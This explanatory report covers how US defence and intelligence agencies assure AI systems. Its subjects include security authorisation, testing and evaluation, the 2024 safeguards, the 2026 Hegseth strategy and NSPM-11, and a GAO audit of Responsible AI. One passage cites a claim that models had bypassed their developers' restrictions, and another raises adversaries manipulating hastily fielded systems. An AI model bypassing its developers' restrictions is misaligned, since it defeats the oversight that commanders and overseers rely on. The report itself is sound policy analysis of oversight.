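# Safety, oversight and trust as AI enters government and classified military use

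## How governments decide whether an AI system can be trusted

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for office work, intelligence analysis and finding military targets. Until recently most of these systems were narrow, such as a program trained only to pick out vehicles in drone video. In the past few years agencies have also begun to buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time, from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Much of this activity is in the United States, and much of that is in the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

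Assurance, the official term for earning trust in an AI system, means producing evidence that the system will behave as required in the conditions where people will use it. The evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that the system matches its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the job.

Before staff start using an AI system, officials have to decide whether it is secure, whether it works, whether the intended use is lawful, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Different officials handle these questions and look at different evidence. A good answer to one question doesn't answer the others. For example, a system can be secure against intruders and still produce false information.

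Suppose an intelligence office inside the Pentagon wants to use a commercial language model on a classified network to write a one-page summary of the day's incoming reports. An analyst will sometimes check the summary against the reports, but on busy days it may go to a commander unchecked.

### The rules up to 2024

The Department of Defense's first rules on autonomy were for weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for supervised systems that defend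 a base or a ship against sudden attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that, contrary to a common misreading, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

The Department of Defense released a revised version of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in January 2023. An official speaking on background called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to the department. The Arms Control Association, which works for arms limits, pointed out that the revision still leaves "appropriate levels" of judgment undefined.

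Some of the smaller edits matter for assurance, though. The 2012 text required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 text requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of this, a standard that is more realistic but also harder to breach. In urgent cases, the 2012 text let senior officials seek a waiver of the review, except for the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. The 2023 text also expressly excludes systems that are not weapons.

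In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles, which cover military AI of every kind. "Responsible" requires staff to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain answerable for the AI they build and use. "Equitable" requires the Pentagon to take deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" requires the relevant people to understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" requires each system to have explicit, well-defined uses, and testers to examine its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. "Governable" requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

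Two more documents set out how to put the principles into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set six tenets for Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. They cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. An implementation pathway with 64 lines of effort followed in 2022. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads and issues guidance, and the military services and defence agencies do most of the work and find the people for it. GAO's audit examines their progress.

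None of this was binding on the intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden issued in October as NSM-25, covered them too. It directed agencies to use powerful AI with appropriate safeguards, and it made an institute in the Commerce Department the contact point for companies willing to have their models tested before release. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which the White House presented as the first governance guidance for AI in national-security missions, bans some uses. For others, which it labels "high-impact", it sets minimum practices that agencies had 180 days to begin following. AI in autonomous weapons stays under Directive 3000.09. A new presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, followed in June 2026, and a revision of 3000.09 is still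 pending.

### Getting onto the network

Under the rules before the 2026 orders, the summariser first needs an authority to operate, which is an official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) describes how to get one. The system's owner categorises it by the sensitivity of its data, then selects matching security controls and puts them in place. An assessor checks the controls, and the file then goes to an authorizing official.

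The authorizing official must be a government employee, ideally a senior leader from the part of the organisation that will use the system, and may not delegate the decision. The system's file contains a security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with a schedule for fixing them. The official adds a document recording the decision, which can be approval, approval with conditions, permission to test only, or refusal. If the risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of the service or agency must first record agreement or disagreement. The authorizing official can withdraw approval at any time.

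If the model runs in a commercial cloud, the cloud service also needs the right impact level, the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data on it may be. Level 2 covers public information and level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information, while classified networks need levels 6 and 7. The grade applies only to the cloud service, so a level 6 approval shows that a vendor's hosting can protect secrets, but not that the model summarises accurately.

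Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the infrastructure that hosts an AI model needs an authority to operate, but the model itself does not. The model goes through a lighter cybersecurity assessment, and the results go into the host system's file, along with the model's source, training background, scan results and security tests. The file should also include the model's test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) results. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance" and need only consider the performance figures when judging risk. According to the guide, there is no general answer to how much security evidence is enough.

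Adding a new model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", although the security team must still check it and the authorizing official makes the final decision. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that an authority to operate covers a combination of people, processes and technology for one mission. A second office that wants the same summariser for different work therefore needs a separate approval, while replacing the model usually does not require one, even though it may change every sentence of the summaries. This is defensible as a security rule, but it would make no sense as a rule for judging whether the summaries are any good.

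Carroll's main complaint is that the process is too slow. She quotes a former intelligence officer who blamed software for civilian deaths and recalled urgent fixes "sitting on the shelf" while they waited for approval. She also argues that assessors rarely combine knowledge of new commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the procedure, so the result is often "compliance theater". The second criticism seems more serious for AI, because faster approvals would not fix the problem. The evidence on speed is thin. Carroll looked for baseline data on how long approvals take and found none, and her case rests largely on documents and practitioners' accounts.

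The Pentagon has begun to change the procedure. In September 2025 it announced a successor that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. MeriTalk, a trade publication, described it as a replacement for the old framework. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* regroups the old steps into five new phases and still includes the approval decision, or authorization, in the phase called "onboard".

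### Finding out whether it works

The Pentagon's operational test office independently evaluates major weapons in realistic conditions. It oversees the largest acquisition programmes and others designated for its attention, which are unlikely to include one office's purchase of an AI summariser. The summariser falls instead under the 2024 White House framework, where its treatment depends almost entirely on how the office uses it.

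The framework presumes a use is high-impact if the model is the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis. It also forbids distributing a report based solely on AI output without a warning that tells readers so. If an analyst goes back to the underlying reports and writes the final page, the presumption no longer applies, though the use could still count as high-impact when a risky decision rests mainly on the model's output. The same software can therefore be high-impact when analysts are too busy to do that work and exempt when they have time. Someone in the agency has to decide how to classify software that may be used both ways.

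If the agency treats the summariser as high-impact, it must write a risk and impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its expected benefit, how the model might fail and the quality of the data behind it. It must also test the model in a realistic setting, which might mean running it on old reports that analysts have already summarised, counting what it leaves out or makes up, and seeing whether readers notice. Where practicable, a reviewer who took no part in building the system must evaluate it for this use and make the evaluation available to the agency's AI Governance Board. If the agency finds that the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, it should not use the tool.

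No one signs off on an AI system's performance in quite the way the authorizing official signs off on its security. The nearest equivalent is the agency's Chief AI Officer, who oversees compliance and either chairs the board or names its chair. The officer can waive any of the minimum practices in writing for up to a year at a time, for example if following one would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

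### Law and responsibility

A new autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must have a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding, both in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel. The lawyers must address all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Directive 3000.09 does not require either review for the summariser, because it is not a weapon, even if a commander uses its summary to choose what to strike.

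Its legal limits come from general law and from the uses that the White House framework bans. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights. They may use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They may not remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Lawyers sit on the AI Governance Board, and privacy and civil-liberties officers watch for misuse and report at least once a year. The framework has no equivalent of the weapons review, which takes place at fixed points before development and before fielding.

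That may be unavoidable, since the legal problems with a general-purpose model lie mostly in how it is used. Using a model to summarise reports on a foreign tank brigade raises few legal questions, but using the same model, unchanged, to summarise reports on American protesters raises many. A lawyer who approves the purchase therefore sees very few of the uses that will later need approval.

Formally, military AI must operate within a responsible human chain of command, and agencies must have ways of holding developers, operators and users accountable for mistakes. If an AI summariser omits the line identifying a building as a clinic, the analyst who passed on the summary and the commander who acted on it are both responsible. The vendor's duties depend on its contract.

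The information available to the people overseeing an AI system matters more than their formal responsibility for it. Operators of a high-impact system must be trained in how it is expected to fail and have access to regular monitoring results. Agencies must also counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A commander who receives only a fluent summary, with the source reports several clicks away, is fully responsible for any error but unlikely to catch it.

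### Why general-purpose models strain the process

The principle of reliability depends on a system having "explicit, well-defined uses", which can be written down for a target-recognition program. But in NSM-25, the White House expected systems built on a shared, multi-purpose capability to take over many jobs done by separate, purpose-built tools. Staff given such a system to summarise documents will soon ask it to translate a document, compare two sources or draft a recommendation, and a test of its summaries is weak evidence of how well it does those other tasks.

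Variable output is a harder problem, which the Pentagon's office for developmental testing explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Engineers can test an aircraft at selected speeds and altitudes and infer its behaviour in between because they have a theory of how aircraft behave. Machine learning has no such theory, and small changes in the input can produce "chaotic changes" in the output. The summariser may omit different details when a request is reworded, or even when the same request is repeated. The office concludes that comprehensive testing and fixed configurations are unrealistic and that evaluation must continue after fielding. It has a guidebook and emerging guidance, but no formally approved policy of its own yet. The number of trials needed to rule out a rare error adds a statistical difficulty.

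*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) identifies a weakness in technology readiness levels, the nine-point scale the Pentagon uses to grade how mature a technology is. A model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data or hallucinate, producing false statements that sound plausible. Browne and Bailey propose five further gates: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and the readiness of the people who will use the system. They also argue that no score makes a model ready in general, because whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations. They wrote for narrow systems with specific tasks, and it is not obvious how to apply their gates to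 a model with no fixed task.

Vendors release new versions of their models every few months, and test results apply only to the version tested. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when the software changes after initial operational tests. The Department of Defense guide calls for security scans whenever a new model goes into a system, and for the conditions for retraining to be set before the system enters service. It leaves the thresholds for acceptable performance to the CDAO and the system's owners.

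The vendor holds most of the information an evaluator would want. Under the White House framework, an agency that cannot see the data behind a model must obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor and record the data's general provenance and quality as far as practicable. In practice, the agency would be relying on the vendor's description of its own product. Browne and Bailey suggest contract clauses on performance and data rights, so that the military does not end up with a model it can neither update nor inspect. These clauses would help only if the vendor needs the contract enough to agree to them.

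### Measuring adoption and measuring trust

Agencies can easily count their AI users, contracts and use cases, which are specific tasks for which an office uses AI. CDAO officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026, but that total does not show how many had been tested.

Adoption figures show how many people use an AI system, but judging whether it can be trusted requires figures on tests done, risks identified, outputs monitored and failures recorded. For a tool that summarises reports, the adoption figure might be that 4,000 analysts opened it last month. The evidence relevant to trust would be how many of its summaries someone compared with the source reports, how many contained made-up information, and what the office did about it. Comparing the two sets of figures gives a rough measure of whether oversight has kept up with use.

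Usage and test records are only a rough guide to whether an AI system can be trusted. Heavy use does not show that a system works, and even a carefully tested model can go wrong in its first week. An office can also run an untested model for a year without harm, so showing that a system has failed requires a record of the failure, not just a missing test report.

Secrecy makes such records scarce. NSM-25 has a classified annex, and the annual inventories of high-impact uses go to the national security adviser. The framework did require departments to publish the number of waivers each year, and oversight officers to publish what they could of their reports, but outsiders can learn very little about any one system from a count of waivers. The same problem arose earlier with weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review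 that the 2012 directive created. At a Pentagon briefing in January 2023, campaigners asked whether any had done so since, and an official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons systems. Outsiders could not tell whether no weapon had needed the review or several had passed it. They also cannot tell whether an AI tool on a classified network with no published failures has had none. Auditors with security clearances can see more than the public, so their reports are some of the best evidence available.

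## The 2026 orders to speed up military and intelligence AI

In 2026 the Trump administration changed many of these rules through two documents. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the first, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, on January 9. It applies only to the Pentagon. President Trump signed the second, NSPM-11, on June 5. It also covers the intelligence agencies and replaces President Biden's NSM-25. Both call for much faster adoption. Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the possible obstacles to fielding AI, while Trump's memorandum requires it.

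### The Pentagon's January strategy

The Department of War (2026) strategy directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It came out on the same day as two related memos, and Hegseth gave a speech three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight.

Most of the early effort goes into seven "pace-setting projects", each under one leader who must show progress every month. Three are for warfighting. Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology developers together to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal aims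 to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant aims to make deterrence more dynamic, though the strategy barely explains how. The remaining two are for everyday work. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the Pentagon's three million staff "at all classification levels", and Enterprise Agents works out how to deploy agents in office workflows.

Hegseth also told the CDAO to agree a schedule with vendors so that the Pentagon can field each new model within 30 days of its public release. This is now a primary criterion for buying models. Read literally, the rule requires the Pentagon to be able to field models that quickly, but doesn't oblige every office to switch. The security process can sometimes be finished in time, since adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorization. Performance testing is harder to fit in. An office with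 two or three weeks to check a new version of its summariser could run it on a set of old reports and compare the results with the previous version's. But it would learn little about rare errors, or about whether analysts stop checking the summaries once they get used to them.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs a new monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, authorities to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification". He wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

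Much of what protects the military from a bad AI system is the department's own policy rather than statute. This includes Directive 3000.09, the five ethical principles and the Responsible AI tenets, so the board apparently could waive requirements based on them. The strategy sets no criteria or time limit for waivers and doesn't require officials to report them outside the department. The 2024 White House framework, by contrast, limited how long its waivers lasted and required officials to report them to the White House.

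Congress has closed part of this gap. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the notice must include the reason for the waiver, its duration and a description of the weapon or technology, and may have a classified annex. The board can't waive this duty because it is set by law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for the Pentagon's programme managers, presents the strategy's 30-day rule alongside binding provisions of the same act.

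The strategy requires the CDAO to track how quickly the projects deploy AI, how long their operational cycles take, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect the mission. Future resources will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Hegseth doesn't ask for error rates or failure counts. The CDAO could include them under "mission impact", but managers have little reason to look for mistakes when their budgets depend on usage.

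### Responsible AI and "any lawful use"

Responsible AI is covered in one paragraph, under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The paragraph rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and calls for models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". The CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion for buying models. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

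Hegseth neither mentions nor repeals the five ethical principles. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, which implied, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The older documents considered a system responsible if people had tested it, could audit it and could switch it off. The strategy's paragraph is about whether a model is free of ideology and of its vendor's restrictions. A good objectivity benchmark might catch some false answers, but it wouldn't show whether a model can do the job an office bought it for.

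AI companies publish usage policies that forbid certain uses of their models, and customers normally have to accept them. The "any lawful use" clause removes those restrictions, so the remaining limits come from the law and the government's own policies. Supporters of the clause argue that a private company shouldn't decide how a democracy's armed forces fight. Even critics of the administration partly accept this argument. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call it "problematic in several ways" to leave such decisions to the private sector. They object to the timing, because the Pentagon now has a reason to prefer vendors with the fewest restrictions just when it lacks the capacity to check what any of them deliver.

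The clause also depends heavily on what counts as "lawful". Government lawyers will usually decide that, often in secret, and a vendor that disagrees may never learn how the military used its model. Anthropic refused to accept the clause, and the dispute that followed shaped several parts of NSPM-11.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. For adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". For adaptation, they should use commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where commercial products don't meet security or mission needs.

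Under the assurance pillar, every AI system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including those it wasn't intended to operate in. A system is steerable if its internal behaviour can be shaped towards a set of objectives, and controllable if people can monitor it and take corrective action. These definitions are sensible, but the memorandum doesn't specify how reliable a system must be or who decides. Agencies must also carry out "rigorous" testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

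The same pillar requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers, because the model they evaluated will stay the same until the government agrees to a change. But a vendor that finds a dangerous flaw in a fielded model can't repair or withdraw it on its own. How much this matters depends on how fast officials respond, and the memorandum sets no deadline. It also doesn't require retesting each time the government approves a new version.

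Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use. Agencies may not develop or use AI for censorship, for building in an ideological slant, or for surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". The surveillance ban adds little to the law, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. The 2024 framework was more concrete, because it listed particular uses that agencies had to avoid. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and liberties of "American citizens". These protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons, as the group points out.

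*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Both say Congress needs to be involved, for somewhat different reasons. Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), argues that the memorandum prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance without settling who may decide what the prohibition covers. He thinks Congress should decide, rather than the AI company, the executive branch or the courts.

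NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, for instance to meet an operational need or to test a system, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients it expects agencies to turn the pillars into contract requirements.

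Kane and Chaudhry describe this as an order to drop companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology. That was probably the intention, but NSPM-11's wording is less direct and doesn't include the phrase "any lawful use." A company would lose its contracts over a usage policy only if it repeatedly insisted on the policy and an official decided that doing so conflicted with one of the pillars, most likely the rule that no company may be able to prevent the use of a system. The vagueness may make the clause more effective as a threat, because a company that can't tell what would lose it its contracts has good reason to avoid objecting to anything.

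### What became of NSM-25's safeguards

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which probably includes the 2024 framework. Until June 2026, the framework's rules on risk assessment, realistic testing and warnings to readers could all apply to the intelligence office's AI summariser. No presidential rule now requires these steps, although an agency's own policies may still do so until it updates them.

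The memorandum does order a replacement. It gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for such systems across the government, 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in them. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's rules for civilian agencies. Those rules have their own high-impact AI category and minimum practices, so the new policy could bring back many of the old safeguards. EPIC is right to complain that NSPM-11 itself gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

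As Nguyen explains, the Biden administration relied on companies to volunteer their models for pre-release testing by a civilian standards body. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national-security agencies and makes assurance part of the contract, while an executive order of June 2 sets up a separate voluntary review. Agencies with access to classified data can build more realistic tests than a civilian institute. But they are also the customers, and their leaders are under orders to adopt AI quickly.

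Experts disagree about how much NSPM-11 departs from NSM-25. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change", because both memoranda hold human commanders responsible for military AI, but he questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out such a policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution after a year and a half of hands-off directives. He cites its requirement for rigorous testing, and attributes the shift partly to models that had bypassed their developers' restrictions.

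They can all find support in the text, because NSPM-11 keeps many of the aims of NSM-25 but drops the procedures. The procedures matter more for assurance, because an agency can say it values reliability without testing anything, whereas the 2024 minimum practices required it to test high-impact systems unless it obtained a waiver.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

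Hegseth regards military AI as a long race in which commercial models improve so quickly that troops "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He thinks the Pentagon will learn more from giving operators systems and collecting their feedback within days than from central planning. NSPM-11 adds that America's competitors are already using military AI with little regard for human oversight. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet on the memorandum, describes the earlier rules, NSM-25, as a burden on adoption that fostered dependence on single vendors, but gives no evidence that the rules caused this dependence.

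Delay is certainly a problem, and Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of many internal barriers "long overdue". They report that an authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and that in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers nobody reported getting one in under six months. A new system could therefore enter service with a model that its vendor has already replaced several times.

This is a good argument for faster security approvals, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon spends too long on performance testing. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional security approval the default for models that change often, and keep a separate, independent test of whether a model does what its vendor claims. They also argue that testing doesn't slow adoption overall, because operators tend to avoid systems they don't trust. That is plausible, though they offer no figures for how often operators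 do this.

Learning through use works best when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Someone who asks a chatbot for a memo can correct a bad draft, but if an AI agent recommends the wrong target, people may die, and perhaps nobody will trace the error to the software. The strategy applies the same approach to risk in both cases. GenAI.mil and Agent Network were due to demonstrate results within six months, under the same measures of speed.

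Kane and Chaudhry's main example of what can go wrong is from 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries operated largely automatically, and their crews had become used to trusting them. When the system's assumptions proved wrong, the crews had no way to question the sensor readings. Patriot had already been tested for decades, so the case suggests that more tests alone aren't enough and that testers need to include the operators, working at the speed of a real operation.

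Their figures on language models are less convincing. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those questions test what a model remembers, whereas the summariser works from reports it is given. The benchmark's age and this difference make the figures a poor guide to the models the Pentagon is fielding now. Better figures would have to come from the kind of independent testing Kane and Chaudhry want.

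### Who owns assurance, and who pays for it

Kane and Chaudhry criticise NSPM-11 most sharply. They write that it named no office responsible for assurance and directed no funding for assurance. EPIC objects that the memorandum lacks a framework of rights protections. Nguyen is more favourable. He believes the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements", but he asks Congress to write its main elements into law and fund independent evaluation.

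The claim about ownership is partly right, because NSPM-11 does assign the job of writing the rules. It gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and the NSA Director 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. By the same deadline, the Secretary of Defense, acting through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard TEVV methods to two White House officials for review.

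These assignments leave out a good deal, however. The joint strategy must establish "baseline AI security practices", and its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical systems. Those are traditional computer security goals, not measures of accuracy. The TEVV methods should address performance more directly, but no office is assigned to apply them to each new model, and nobody has explicit power to stop a model that fails. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for lawful use, but few of them could run a technical evaluation themselves.

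Kane and Chaudhry consider two existing offices that might take on the work. The CDAO's Responsible AI team has been doing some of it, but has lost people to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. The operational test office lost about half its staff in 2025. Congress also ordered a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee in the 2026 defence act, but none existed by August, although their deadlines had passed.

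The memorandum provides no money, as Kane and Chaudhry point out. It makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations" and repeats the condition for particular items, such as an AI test range for national-security uses. This is partly unavoidable, because only Congress can appropriate money. But the Pentagon can move funds it already has, and in January Hegseth did so for the pace-setting projects, using money from the previous year's budget law and a reserve for speeding up AI. He made no similar commitment to evaluation. Kane and Chaudhry suggest making evaluation, along with staff, computing power and data, a pace-setting project of its own, with a leader who controls a budget.

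They mistakenly write that NSPM-11 requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. The published memorandum has no such deadline. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy and applies only to the Pentagon. NSPM-11 gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can bring in advanced models rapidly. An intelligence agency outside the Pentagon could therefore take three months to test a model and still comply with NSPM-11.

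### Which deadlines the government has met

The seven pace-setting projects were due to hold their first demonstrations with users by July 9. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the Pentagon had missed that deadline and had said nothing publicly about the projects' status. Some projects may have held classified demonstrations. But a missed deadline is harder to excuse under a strategy that measures success by speed, and without a public update, outsiders can't tell whether the projects ran into technical trouble or just ran late.

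The policies due under NSPM-11 are harder to check. The government-wide policy on AI in national-security systems and a classified annex were due on September 3. The new buying procedures, the joint assurance strategy and the TEVV methods were due on October 3. It is unclear whether agencies met these deadlines. They could have completed some of the work without any public sign, since the annex is secret and officials need to publish the TEVV methods only "where appropriate". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon introduced new guidance on that subject on September 8. The guidance covers how developers build software, so it doesn't replace a general policy on the use of AI.

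The revised Directive 3000.09 was also due on September 3, with yearly reviews after that. In a letter of June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks. He warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", hoping that host countries would then restrict American bases. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. Horowitz is less worried about the fact of a revision than about its content, because officials already expected one and he thinks it makes sense given how fast the technology has changed.

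Much of the debate over the revision's content is about which systems the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the directive's senior review could apply to targeting software as well as to drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors a narrower change, tightening the existing terms, because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and fully autonomous weapons. The revision was still pending when that article appeared in late July, and no new version seems to have been publicly announced by early December.

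After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, Bessent's version is stricter than the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a human in the loop.

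The Pentagon has published far more about its plans to expand autonomous forces. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of November 30 sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and October 1, 2027 for its first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs.

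## The audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme

When Hegseth issued his strategy in January 2026, the Pentagon had not finished carrying out the Responsible AI plan it published in 2022. GAO was already auditing the programme because the Senate Armed Services Committee, in its report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, had asked it to review how the Pentagon was implementing and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. GAO released its findings on October 14 as report GAO-27-107837.

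The auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a small news site's summary of the report. They questioned CDAO officials, drew on CDAO's records and surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and that the case summaries include information up to March 2026. Officials therefore answered the survey before Hegseth recast Responsible AI as freedom from ideology and from vendors' restrictions, so it shows how well the older programme was working but not how the 2026 orders affected it.

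### Who runs the programme

CDAO officials told GAO that they take a "federated" approach, in which CDAO gives guidance and the components, such as the military services and defence agencies, do the work. One of the first tasks they completed was to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads. The Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent group of working-level officials set up in May 2021, is meant to connect everyone involved.

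The intelligence office's own agency therefore works out how to apply the six tenets to the summariser, and the council is the natural place to ask how another agency tested similar software.

Three offices in CDAO share the work. The Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and for easing policy barriers. The Policy Branch uses "sandboxes", joint exercises with other agencies that compare AI uses with existing policy to find gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect and share lessons from across the department.

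The division's two jobs could easily conflict, but the Pentagon has always presented them as a single job. Like Kane and Chaudhry, it argued in its 2022 plan that people adopt AI faster when they trust it.

The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, described them as a memo and "not a department instruction" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department has signalled that officials should follow them, she said, and people who build AI at the Pentagon understand that they matter. But ignoring them doesn't break a rule in the way that ignoring a formal instruction would.

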